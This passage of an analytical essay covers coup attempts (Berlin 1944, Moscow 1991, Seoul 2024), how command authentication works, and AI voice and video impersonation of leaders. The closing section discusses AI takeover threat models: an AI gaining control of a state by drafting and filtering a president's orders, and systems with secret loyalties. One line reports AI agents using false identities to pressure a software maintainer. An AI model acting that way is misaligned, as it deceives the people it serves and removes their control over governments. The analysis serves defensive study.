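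3. A second told the troops to occupy transmitters and telephone exchanges, arrest regional party leaders and senior SS officers, and take over the concentration camps.
4. Four more contained martial-law decrees, including a ban on carrying weapons and an instruction to keep working as normal.

Only the Valkyrie order was part of the official plan. *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group* (Stauffenberg, 1944) announced Hitler's death and claimed, in Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben's name, that the government had made him supreme commander. The government had not appointed him, and he held no command. The message also blamed the crisis on party leaders who, it said, were trying to seize power for themselves. This gave the army a reason to act against the party and gave officers a reason to distrust any Nazi official who rang to say that Hitler was alive.

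Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia at 12.42 p.m. on 20 July 1944. It killed four people but only slightly injured Hitler. Stauffenberg flew back to Berlin believing he had succeeded, but his colleagues there waited for confirmation. Olbricht had alerted troops on 15 July for an attempt that Stauffenberg cancelled, and had passed the alert off as an exercise, an excuse he could hardly use again. He and Albrecht Mertz von Quirnheim launched Valkyrie at about 4 p.m., according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944*.

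Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Reserve Army, was supposed to issue the order. He telephoned headquarters first, learned that Hitler was alive, and refused. The conspirators locked him up and sent orders in his name anyway.

Many people obeyed the conspirators' orders. Troops in and around Berlin marched on the government quarter. In Paris the army disarmed the SS and the Gestapo for several hours, and commanders in Vienna, Prague and Kassel carried out some of the instructions. But most district headquarters received the orders late, at the same time as opposing ones from Hitler's headquarters, so officers there had two official messages, each implying that the other was a fraud.

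Major Otto Ernst Remer commanded the guard battalion that was sealing off the government quarter. One of his officers, apparently Lieutenant Hans Hagen, warned him that something was wrong, according to the officer's first-person account in the German periodical Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte (1955). The wording of the order on the transfer of power had made the officer suspicious. He also thought he had seen a retired field marshal drive past in full uniform, though he was probably mistaken. Remer said he was uneasy too. The officer offered to take a motorcycle and find out the truth from Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister.

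When Remer went to Goebbels's office with orders to arrest him, Goebbels said that Hitler was alive, rang headquarters and handed Remer the receiver. Remer had met Hitler and recognised his voice, a test that a good imitation could now pass. Hitler told him to crush the revolt in Berlin, and Remer changed sides.

This call is the most famous moment of the day, partly because the regime publicised it. Goebbels gave his own version on the radio within a week. Papers Past's *Goebbels's Account* reports him saying that the plotters had used communication channels available to them for a time. Lancaster University's *CWD Honorary Researcher Publishes Article on Hitler Assassination Plot* credits the historian Winfried Heinemann with overturning the belief, which began as Nazi propaganda, that Remer's battalion put down the coup. The call won over one battalion, while the teleprinter messages from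 headquarters and the evening's radio broadcasts reached commanders across Germany and occupied Europe. Inside the conspirators' own building, staff officers who had begun to doubt their orders armed themselves and freed Fromm, who had four of the leaders shot that night.

According to Taylor, a writer of popular military history, the conspirators had thought cutting the headquarters' radio, telephone and teleprinter links was as necessary as killing Hitler. General Erich Fellgiebel, who had this task, managed only a partial and temporary blackout. By late afternoon Hitler and his staff could reach anyone they liked.

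In Berlin in 1944, officers checked a suspicious order with Hitler, the real head of state, as a designer of safeguards would want, and so kept a genocidal government in power for another nine months. Checking who gave an order protects whoever is in charge, and the officers had no comparable way to check whether Hitler's own orders were lawful.

### Moscow: a president declared ill

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials flew to Foros in Crimea, where the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on holiday. The KGB had just cut his telephone lines. The visitors asked him to approve a state of emergency or hand his powers to the vice president, Gennady Yanayev, and he refused both. Unlike Atahualpa, who had kept issuing genuine orders for his captors to send out, Gorbachev gave the officials none, so they had to invent a reason for his silence.

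The next morning Soviet radio announced that Gorbachev could not carry out his duties because of his health. Vice President Yanayev took over under an article of the constitution that let him act for a president who was unable to serve. He joined seven others, among them the heads of the KGB and the defence and interior ministries, in a State Committee on the State of Emergency. Tanks from two army divisions drove into Moscow.

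The plotters used the line of succession, and Yanayev was the designated successor, but their claim that Gorbachev was too ill to govern was false. They promised a medical report but never published one. An American president can reclaim his powers by letter, but that procedure would not have helped Gorbachev, who had no way to send one. He and his family recorded a video in which he said that he was healthy, but they hid the tape because they could not get it out. He followed events on a small radio that picked up foreign stations.

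#### The nuclear briefcases

The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a nuclear briefcase, known as Cheget. It connected its holder to the system through which the leaders would discuss an attack and authorise a launch, but it did not fire missiles itself.

By later accounts, Gorbachev's briefcase lost its link when the telephones went dead, and the officers who looked after it took it back to Moscow the next day. Between 18 and 21 August, Gorbachev, who alone had the lawful right to decide on nuclear war, could neither approve nor forbid a launch. The other two briefcases were in the defence ministry, which had joined the coup. The minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of the plotters, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, was his subordinate.

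No evidence has emerged that the committee thought of using nuclear weapons, and the public record does not settle whether Yazov and Moiseyev could have given a valid launch order without the president. According to accounts published afterwards, the heads of the three services that operated most of the strategic weapons had agreed among themselves to ignore any launch order from the committee. They were Yuri Maksimov of the missile forces, Vladimir Chernavin of the navy and Yevgeny Shaposhnikov of the air force.

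This claim is plausible, but it was never tested, because nobody gave them a nuclear order. It was also convenient, since by the time the story came out, generals in Moscow had reason to say they had opposed the coup. Shaposhnikov, who also said he had urged Yazov to call off the coup, became defence minister on 23 August. He replaced Moiseyev, who had held the post for a day.

Even if all three men told the truth, they would have been improvising negative control that no regulation gave them. That control also depended on who happened to hold which job. Marshal Akhromeev, whose caution had helped to keep human officers in the Perimeter bunker, broke off his holiday in August 1991 to offer the committee his help, and killed himself after the coup failed.

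#### Why nobody stormed the parliament

Boris Yeltsin had won the presidency of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, two months earlier. On 19 August he climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament, known as the White House, and called the committee's seizure of power unconstitutional. In signed decrees, he declared its orders void in Russia and threatened to prosecute officials who carried them out. A republic's president had no settled right to command Soviet troops. But an officer who did not want to obey Yazov, and who would have been seen as a mutineer a day earlier, could now say that he was respecting an elected president.

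Some units went over to Yeltsin that day, including a few tank crews outside the White House. The committee prepared an assault for the night of 20 August, led by the KGB's Alpha and Vympel special forces. Tens of thousands of people stood around the building, and the assault never took place. Three young men died that night when a crowd blocked armoured vehicles in a nearby underpass, and in the morning Yazov ordered the army out of the city.

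Almost everything known about what happened inside the units in those hours comes from what people said later. Alpha's commander, Viktor Karpukhin, said that he had refused to attack. Others in the unit said that officers and men under him had told him they would not go. The committee's leaders, who were facing trial, denied ever giving a final order. These versions can't all be right, but in all of them the men who would have done the shooting did not want to. Alpha had taken part in an attack on the television tower in Vilnius that January, in which civilians died, and the leadership in Moscow had then denied responsibility. Many army officers remembered a similar experience in Tbilisi in 1989 and had learned to expect politicians to blame them for the dead.

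On 21 August several of the plotters flew to Crimea to see Gorbachev. He refused to receive them until they had restored his telephone lines, and within hours he was giving orders again. By then the army was already leaving Moscow, so the second channel, which had been so important in Berlin, only confirmed the coup's failure.

### Seoul: genuine orders from a genuine president

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, claiming that there were "anti-state forces" within the opposition. He had not been captured or impersonated.

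South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law in wartime or a comparable emergency, and the president judges whether such an emergency exists. But the president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members votes to end it. Yoon could therefore keep it in force only if fewer than 151 members voted to end it.

The Constitutional Court's judgment, translated in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, describes how he tried to ensure this. He told the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to send troops to the Assembly, and some arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get in. He told the head of the army's Special Warfare Command, among others, to break down the door and pull out the people inside. He rang the national police commissioner six times, and the commissioner closed the Assembly grounds. Kim had the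 military counterintelligence commander look for the Speaker and the party leaders so that they could be arrested if necessary. Other soldiers entered the election commission, took the phones of the staff on duty and photographed its computer system. A proclamation issued under martial law also banned all activity by the Assembly and the parties.

These orders would have passed any authentication check, but an officer could still see from their content that something was wrong. He did not need to know whether the country faced a secret emergency, because even in a real one the president had no right to stop the Assembly from voting.

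#### How the orders lost force on the way down

Several officers later testified that they had delayed the operation or not carried out their orders. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defence Command said that he had held up clearance for the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. This delayed them by about forty minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, from the same command, said that he had been ordered to bring members out of the building and had told his reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The head of the Special Warfare Command, Kwak Jong-geun, said that Yoon had telephoned him with the order to drag people out and that he had not carried it out. Yoon disputed this.

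All three spoke after the attempt had failed, and Kwak was facing prosecution, so they had reason to describe hesitation as principle. But the outcome broadly supports their accounts. Armed special forces were inside a parliament building defended by clerks, legislators and passers-by, and nobody died. Regan, Seo and Bae (2026), in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, describe citizens and parliamentary staff barricading the entrances on live television. Some legislators climbed the fence to get in.

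At about 1 a.m., 190 members of the National Assembly voted unanimously to end martial law. That was 39 more than they needed, so the soldiers could have blocked the vote by keeping out or removing 40 of them. The soldiers' helicopters had landed shortly before midnight. If they had landed forty minutes earlier, far fewer members would have been inside.

The troops began to withdraw after the vote, and Yoon lifted martial law at about 4.30 a.m. The Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's speed to the resistance of citizens and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Very few people openly refused that night. Most of those who helped to stop Yoon instead walked slowly, asked for clarification or did only the harmless part of what he wanted.

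#### What the courts decided

On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. None of its eight justices dissented on the merits, as I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* notes. Yoon had complained of the opposition's budget cuts and its 22 impeachment motions. The court accepted that he sincerely thought the Assembly was abusing its power but found no emergency, since he could have used his veto or gone to court. Yoon also said he had meant martial law only as a warning. Hong, a Korean judge, stresses the court's answer in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*: the law does not recognise martial law declared as a warning, and a president's own sense of crisis is not enough to justify it.

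The court also found that Yoon had broken procedure. He had briefly told the prime minister and some other ministers what he was about to do, but had not let them discuss it. They had not signed the declaration, and he had not notified the Assembly promptly. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for violating the ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation afterwards to hide the lapse, and using his guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Soldiers at the Assembly could not have known about these breaches. A missing signature is good evidence at a trial, but it can help stop an unlawful order only if someone checks for it before the troops leave.

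In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, the gravest charge against him. The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) quotes the judges: "the core of this case lies in sending the military to the National Assembly". They held that martial law can amount to insurrection, even when it looks like a use of constitutional powers, if its purpose is to stop the Assembly from working. Yoon still maintains that declaring martial law is not in itself insurrection, and the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

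A separate case against Yoon shows how a leader might manufacture a trigger condition. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence for sending drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23, but agreed that he had meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers said the flights were a response to the North's rubbish-carrying balloons. If the finding is right, the officers who stalled in December 2024 were lucky that the provocation had failed. Had North Korea been shelling the South, an officer who delayed a helicopter to ask what it was for would have been taking a much bigger risk with his country's safety.

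The courts have also punished people who obeyed. Koo's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* lists sentences of 30 years for the defence minister, 12 for the national police chief and 10 for the police chief of Seoul. The former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, received 15 years. An appeals court upheld the former justice minister's conviction for taking part, reasoning that someone with his career must have known that martial law was unconstitutional (ABC Color, *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano*, 2026). Future ministers and generals will know that a president's order may not excuse them, but also that these trials took place because Yoon lost.

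### What gave people grounds to disobey

| | Berlin 1944 | Moscow 1991 | Seoul 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong with the orders | Hitler was not dead, and the senders had no authority | Gorbachev was not ill, and had refused to hand over power | They came from the president but had an unlawful purpose |
| A second channel to the real leader | Open, and probably decisive | Closed until 21 August | Useless, because the orders were really his |
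| A rival authority | Hitler's headquarters | Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia | The National Assembly |
| Delay and refusal | Fromm refused, and many districts waited | Special forces did not attack | Officers held back aircraft and reinforcements |

A second channel to the real leader is enough only when he is free and disagrees with the orders going out in his name. It would not have helped against Yoon, who gave the orders himself. A captor can cut the channel, as the KGB did to Gorbachev, or sit next to the leader while he talks.

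A rival authority works against a wider range of threats, because it gives soldiers someone else to obey. Yeltsin and the Assembly both provided one, but the Assembly did it better. The constitution gave it the power to end martial law, and everybody watching television knew the moment its decision took effect. Yeltsin's decrees were legally doubtful and needed a crowd to make them effective.

By delaying, the Korean colonels and the German district commanders who waited gained time for something else to arrive, such as a vote or a message from headquarters. Their delay did not by itself end martial law or defeat the coup, and if nothing had been on its way, most of them would probably have obeyed in the end. An officer given an order he dislikes usually wants to know what the other officers will do, since joining the losing side can get him killed. A broadcast or a parliamentary vote is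 powerful partly because all the officers learn the same thing at once, and each knows that the others have heard it too.

Even mild reluctance among officers can often stop an order. In an invented example, an order must pass through five officers, each with an 80% chance of complying with a shocking instruction, so it gets through about 33% of the time. If the leader telephones the fourth officer directly, only two officers need to comply and the chance rises to 64%. Yoon's calls to the police commissioner and the special forces commander may have had this effect. If the same five officers each pass on an ordinary lawful order 99% of the time, it gets through 95% of the time.

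The gap between 33% and 95% exists only because the officers can tell the two kinds of order apart. This was fairly easy in Seoul but very hard in Berlin, because a loyal officer there should have expected an order to restore calm after the death of the head of state. Relying on refusal creates the same always/never dilemma as relying on locks and codes, since officers who can't tell the difference will either obey bad orders or hold up good ones, and a habit of holding up good ones is dangerous in a war.

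### Bad planning as an explanation

A sceptic could argue, with a lot of evidence, that the plots failed because the plotters did their work badly and that none of these protections mattered much.

In Berlin the conspirators did not send their first orders until more than three hours after the bomb went off. They never controlled a radio station, and they left Goebbels with a working telephone. Stauffenberg had to carry the bomb and also run the coup from Berlin, several hundred miles away, which Jander thinks was too much for one man. The introduction to the telex in the German archive calls the follow-up slow and uncoordinated. In Moscow the KGB had men near Yeltsin's country house on the first morning but let him drive to the White House, where his telephones kept working. In Seoul the troops arrived after the politicians, and people got through the police blockade. The judges who sentenced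 Yoon counted it in his favour that he did not seem to have planned the operation carefully.

Each of these mistakes probably made a difference. With three more hours, the German conspirators might have controlled Berlin by the time Hitler could reach it, but because he survived, they would still have had to fight the rest of the army. If the KGB had arrested Yeltsin at his house, people might have had no rival authority to follow.

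But the protections contributed to the mistakes. Plotters plan badly in part because they can't tell many people what they are doing, since most would object. Yoon told most of his ministers and officers nothing until the last moment, so the colonel who controlled the airspace didn't know why helicopter crews were asking to enter it. Stauffenberg did two jobs because he was one of very few men who were both willing to kill Hitler and able to get near him. The Soviet committee was slow to arrest an elected president because it wanted to look like a lawful government. It may also have avoided giving orders that it expected its own men to refuse, in which case there would be no refusal for historians to find.

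The sceptic's better argument is that all three coups failed. Studying only failed coups can make protections look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out cases in which the same protections were present and did not work. One such case is South Korea in May 1980, when the Assembly was due to meet and discuss lifting martial law. Soldiers loyal to General Chun Doo-hwan sealed the building first, the members never voted, and the army went on to kill many civilians in the city of Gwangju. Chun had taken over the high command five months earlier and put his friends in charge of the key units. A court did not convict him of insurrection until 1996, in the same courtroom where Yoon was later sentenced.

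Good planning can therefore defeat these protections, but some take more planning than others. Someone who knows where the lines run can cut a second channel in minutes. Plotters who move quickly can arrest a single rival. A parliament is harder to remove, since in South Korea any 151 of the 300 members can vote to lift martial law, and they live all over the capital. As long as the plot needs people to carry out its orders, the officers and soldiers are the hardest to deal with in advance, because there are thousands of them and most don't know what they will do until someone tells them to fire. Chun needed years of promotions and friendships to be sure of enough of them.

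## Forged orders and forged silence: how commands are authenticated and what AI imitation changes

Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so recognising a leader on the telephone, as Major Remer did in Berlin in 1944, proves very little. Nuclear forces authenticate orders by code rather than by voice, so an impostor who sounded exactly like the president would still need the codes. Most other government orders have much weaker protection.

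### From the president to the launch crew

The American president doesn't carry codes that launch missiles, although people often say so. He has a card, nicknamed the biscuit, with a code that identifies him. According to Knight-Boyle, a machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates the code daily. Published accounts describe four checks between the president and a launch:

1. *Identification.* The president contacts a command centre, probably the one in the Pentagon, and proves who he is with the code. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its implications, as the Congressional Research Service explains.
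2. *Encoding.* The centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. This could take as little as a minute.
3. *Comparison.* Launch crews open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message.
4. *Agreement.* In a land-based missile crew, two officers must turn their keys together. On a submarine, a launch reportedly needs four people.

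The identity code links the caller to the presidency, and the sealed card links the message to the command centre. The two-person rule guards against a single rogue officer. But a code shows only that the caller has it. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months, during which the command centre might have had trouble confirming his identity.

Land-based crews also vote, with five two-officer crews in each squadron of 50 missiles and two crews' votes enough to launch. Knight-Boyle notes that a launch could therefore go ahead even if six officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. But four officers in four different crews could stop it, since each could block their crew's vote. The two-person rule therefore supports negative control. Requiring only two votes supports positive control, so that a launch can still go ahead if some crews are dead or unwilling.

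Launch crews can't judge whether an order is lawful, because they sit underground and know almost nothing about why the president gave it, but senior officers at the command centre are better placed to judge. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once commanded these forces, told Knight-Boyle that if an order came without warning, he would first ask his own operations centre why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. A forger who had the codes would face the same questions. In a real crisis the officers would be less surprised by the order, and with missiles on the way the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

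Congress has begun to address AI's effect on these checks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a policy statement in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities". The statement doesn't specify how to meet this goal. The Defense Department is replacing much of the command network, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to cost $154 billion to maintain and modernise between 2025 and 2034. Knight-Boyle writes that the old equipment was largely safe from cyberattack because it wasn't connected to the internet, and that the new equipment will be more exposed.

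### Orders by telephone and messaging app

Armed forces send most formal orders over secure networks, but people near the top of a government often phone or message one another. President Yoon phoned his police commissioner on the night of martial law, and by Cheney's account, President Bush gave approval by telephone in 2001 to shoot down airliners. In March 2025, senior American officials discussed an imminent attack on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, without noticing that one of them had added a journalist by mistake.

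Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message in transit, but it doesn't prove who is holding the phone at the other end. A minister, governor or police chief who gets an urgent call usually has to rely on a familiar voice, a familiar number and whether the request makes sense. AI imitation mainly makes the voice less reliable.

### The right code word and no emergency

At 9.33 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 20 February 1971, the National Emergency Warning Center in Colorado mistakenly sent an alert to American broadcasters over the news agencies' teleprinter lines. The centre usually sent a weekly test at about that time, and the operator had picked up the wrong tape. The alert was issued in the president's name and ordered stations to stop their normal programmes at once.

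The alert carried that day's genuine code word, "hatefulness". Flawn Williams, who was working at a small Chicago television station, opened a sealed envelope and found the same word inside. He couldn't find the announcement he was supposed to broadcast, so he and his colleagues took the station off the air without explaining why. Every other television station in the city kept broadcasting as usual.

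The cancellations caused more confusion. The first from the Warning Center had no code word, and a later one used the word for starting an alert. By then Williams and his colleagues suspected that an enemy had taken over the news wires. The correct word for ending an alert, "impish", arrived about 40 minutes after the original message.

According to Williams, fewer than half of the country's stations checked whether the alert was authentic, and fewer than a tenth went off the air. Time reported that scores of stations broadcast the emergency. The radio station WTIC confirmed that the alert was an error and continued its normal programmes, according to the WTIC Alumni Site.

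The code word correctly showed that the alert came from the Warning Center, but not that the president had ordered it, and he had not. Most stations responded correctly, but many did so only because they assumed a mistake or never saw the message. Those stations would have done the same in a real attack, and Williams wondered at the time whether an enemy might choose the hour of the weekly test for that reason. The stations that followed the rules most carefully did worse, because they believed a false alert and then distrusted genuine cancellations.

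Richard Nixon ordered an investigation. Hoffbeck (2020) writes that investigators had the real warning tape moved to a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter. Regulators also suspended the activation of alerts by code word alone until December 1972, and in the meantime news agencies had to confirm any alert with the White House first. The added delay of about a minute was worthwhile because the check gave the agencies a second channel to the person who was supposed to have given the order.

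### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

Hawaii's false missile alert began at 8.05 a.m., when a night-shift supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by phoning the day shift and posing as the American military's Pacific Command. MPR News (2018) reported that the drill wrongly included the words "This is not a drill". The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise", but one officer missed it. Two minutes later he sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones and broadcasters across the state.

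Knight-Boyle repeats an early account in which an employee pushed the wrong button. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated and found instead that he had sent the alert on purpose because he thought the threat was real. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the words in the recording make his explanation believable. The Associated Press (2018) reported that his colleagues heard the same call and understood that it was an exercise.

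At the time, the agency did not require a second officer to confirm an alert, according to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. It introduced a two-person rule afterwards. Such a rule would probably have stopped this alert, because the other officers on duty had understood the call correctly.

The agency announced on social media after 13 minutes that the alert was false, but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The FCC told Congress that staff recognised the mistake very quickly, but that the agency had no standard procedure for withdrawing a false alert.

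The alert on people's phones was authentic, since the agency entitled to send it had sent it. Many people believed it because they had no reason to expect a mistake and no way to check. The broadcasters of 1971 could check, but most of them didn't believe the alert or didn't notice it. In both cases, people's expectations mattered at least as much as the message's source.

### Imitating a leader

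On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a video appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers put it on a Ukrainian television channel's website and ran a similar message across the channel's live broadcast, and the video spread on social media. The government had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, and Zelensky quickly recorded a denial. No unit is known to have surrendered because of the video. The head didn't fit the body and the voice sounded wrong, but it probably mattered more that Zelensky was free, in Kyiv and able to reach the public.

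The fake Vladimir Putin address of 5 June 2023 fitted events better. Hackers broadcast it on radio and television in Russian regions near Ukraine, where armed groups had recently crossed the border. A voice like Putin's announced an invasion, martial law in three regions and a general mobilisation, and told residents to evacuate. The Kremlin confirmed the hack and said Putin had given no such speech. There were no reports of a mass evacuation. But the content alone would not have let a listener near the border rule out an invasion, and the address came through a channel people normally trusted.

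In June 2025 someone used a cloned voice and a false Signal account to pose as Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. The impostor targeted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable reported by The Washington Post, and left voice messages for at least two of them. An official said the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. The department warned its embassies but did not say publicly how the targets had recognised the deception. The impostor approached only a few people who regularly dealt with Rubio's office, so there was no public broadcast for Rubio to deny.

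Private approaches like this have sometimes worked. In February 2025 callers using a voice like that of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, asked rich businessmen for money to free kidnapped journalists. One of them, Massimo Moratti, sent nearly a million euros, which police later froze in a Dutch account. Because the request was urgent and secret, he had a reason not to check with anyone. A live video call can also deceive for a while. In September 2024 the American senator Ben Cardin spoke to someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious because of the caller's questions rather than the picture, and ended the call.

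In 2026 it also became harder to prove that a leader was alive and free. American officials sent Delcy Rodríguez genuine photographs of the captive Maduro, but software could have produced similar ones. She did not have to rely on the pictures alone, because Qatari officials had helped to arrange her call with Washington. The image of Mojtaba Khamenei at the ceremony in Qom was probably AI-generated, and it did not help outsiders tell whether anyone was forging his orders.

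In these cases people used AI, but in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had themselves used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer.

None of the false messages is known to have moved troops. But successful deceptions are less likely to become public, and the best-known fakes were broadcasts, which the real leader could contradict within hours. The leader can't contradict a private call to one officer unless the officer checks. The officer could defeat most voice clones by calling back on a number he already had, as long as the leader was free to answer and nobody else controlled the line.

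### False triggers

Under pre-delegation or a letter of last resort, the real leader has already given the authority, and it takes effect when a certain event seems to have happened, such as the government falling silent. An attacker who fakes that silence doesn't have to get a forged order past authentication, because there is no message whose codes a commander could check.

| Measure | What releases the authority | Physical evidence of attack | Human judgement |
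|---|---|---|---|
| American succession law | A death, resignation, removal or inability | Not required | Required: officials must accept that the office is vacant or declare the inability |
| Eisenhower's 1959 instructions for retaliation | A nuclear attack and loss of contact | Required in the Strategic Air Command version; uncertain in the Atlantic one | Required |
| Britain's letters, under the 1983 brief | Signs of a nuclear attack, or four hours without naval broadcasts | Not required for the first envelope | Required |
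| Perimeter | A preliminary command, nuclear explosions and loss of contact | Required | Required at the start and almost certainly at the end |
| North Korea's 2022 law | An attack that endangers the command system | Not specified | Not specified |
| Iran's provincial commands | Loss of contact with the capital | Not publicly known | Required |

Perimeter would probably have been the hardest of these to set off by imitation. Its sensors measured radiation and ground shock, which fake video or audio can't produce, and the leaders had to activate it first. The weakest published rule, at least in its censored form, is the one for the American commander in the Atlantic, because it let him treat silence as evidence of an attack.

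An enemy of Britain might instead want to prevent retaliation by convincing a submarine captain that a destroyed government still existed. If captains listened for the *Today* programme, they were relying on the difficulty of imitating a familiar live broadcast for days. AI makes such imitation much easier, but imitating the navy's coded broadcasts would still require access to the codes.

A false report of a leader's death could trigger succession, as the Valkyrie conspirators intended. The American procedure for declaring a president unable to serve is harder to abuse this way, because it needs the written agreement of several people who can meet in person. Dispersed and secret successors are more vulnerable to impersonation, because few officers would recognise their voices, so officers would have to depend almost entirely on codes.

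Standing instructions like Iran's reduce the need for new orders, but they don't help a commander tell whether an order to stop is genuine or forged.

Human delay and a rival authority are more useful against impersonation. The South Korean colonel who asked what a helicopter flight was for would have put the same question to an impostor. Parliament's vote would also have been hard to fake, because 190 members cast it together in a known building, in front of witnesses. A forged video of a different result might have deceived people for a few minutes, but any member could have contradicted it.

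### How independent the signals are

Defenders of these systems can reply that no single deception would be enough, because commanders need several independent signals. According to the Congressional Research Service, American early warning compares two sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. Officials call this dual phenomenology. A convincing imitation of a general would affect neither source, so the comparison is a strong defence against a forged voice or video on its own.

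The answer depends on the signals staying separate until someone compares them. On 9 November 1979 the North American air defence command, NORAD, saw what looked like a large Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive, data from software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning display for reasons that investigators could not reproduce, though press reports blamed an employee for loading a training tape. The same false attack appeared at once at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon. An officer could have taken this as three command centres agreeing, but all three were showing the same data. Officers recognised the error when they checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no attack.

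A hypothetical example shows how much a shared fault matters. Suppose a rule requires three signals, each of which has a 1% chance of being false in a given crisis. If they are independent, all three will be false in one crisis in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fault or an intruder falsifies all three at once, the risk is about a hundred times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth signal that passes through the same equipment would hardly help.

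AI could make warnings more reliable, but it could also make the signals behind them less independent. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI might compare a suspected launch with the infrared traces of known missiles, or notice a faulty sensor. It also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to use AI to combine data from several sources, which could help officers who have more data than they can read in a few minutes. But if officers see only the program's combined assessment, one error or intrusion could affect every signal at once, as in 1979. Keeping a direct line to the radar and satellite stations would preserve the check that worked that year.

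Real physical evidence can also mislead. After an accidental nuclear explosion, a deceiver would only need to fake the silence or the identity of the attacker. Such a situation would be very hard to arrange deliberately, but someone could exploit an accident or a war already under way.

Requiring more signals also raises the chance of missing a real attack. If each of the three signals appears in 95% of real attacks, independently of the others, all three appear in only about 86%. Someone who wanted to prevent retaliation would need to suppress or discredit only one.

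## An AI that controls the centre without removing the leader

An AI system that already did a government's staff work could have an easier task than a forger, who has to get a false order past people who may be looking for one. The AI could shape genuine orders before anyone signed them. Some writers on AI use the capture of Atahualpa to argue that this kind of control might be enough to take over a state.

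### The argument from Cajamarca

In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejected as simplistic the idea that a new AI, starting in a laboratory with very little money, could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. He argued that Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro had beaten empires without any such advantage. Their guns took two minutes to reload and they mostly fought with swords, but more and more people obeyed them. By Kokotajlo's count, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army.

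He described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". People tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey, so a conqueror can start small and gain allies for the next battle with each victory.

This argument has several weak points. Kokotajlo mentioned that perhaps a dozen other Spanish parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same, so the famous successes are a biased sample. European diseases had also weakened the American empires. Commenters on the talk pointed out that the Spaniards left most local power structures in place, worked through local elites whose languages they did not at first speak, and took a very long time to gain direct control.

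These objections make the comparison poor evidence about how likely an AI takeover is. As a description of a method it survives, and ruling through the existing elite is the part that carries over best. Pizarro did not have to replace the Inca state, because one man's orders already moved it. An AI that read every language the government used and worked in all its offices at once would probably have much finer control than he did, provided officials had given it that access. (An AI that could build its own factories and weapons would not need an existing government at all, and no protection for a chain of command would stop it.)

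### A president at her desk

A president could be alive, well and at her desk, with working telephones and genuine codes, while an AI system controls part of her command. Suppose the system chooses which incoming reports she sees, drafts the orders she signs, and turns her decisions into detailed instructions for the ministries and the armed forces. If it serves aims she doesn't share, it has taken some of her control even though nobody has removed her.

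The aims might be the system's own, if its developers failed to give it the ones they intended, or they might be a person's. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. An attacker might also break into a system that was working as intended.

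This is a form of capture, but the president at her desk may not know that anything is wrong. Atahualpa and his generals knew that he was a prisoner at Cajamarca. Gorbachev also knew that he was a prisoner, and refused to hand over his powers. The president won't refuse or send a warning if she doesn't know, and if an officer rings to ask whether an order is really hers, she will say yes. The closest precedent is the end of Woodrow Wilson's presidency, when his wife and an adviser spoke for him, though his Cabinet knew that he was ill.

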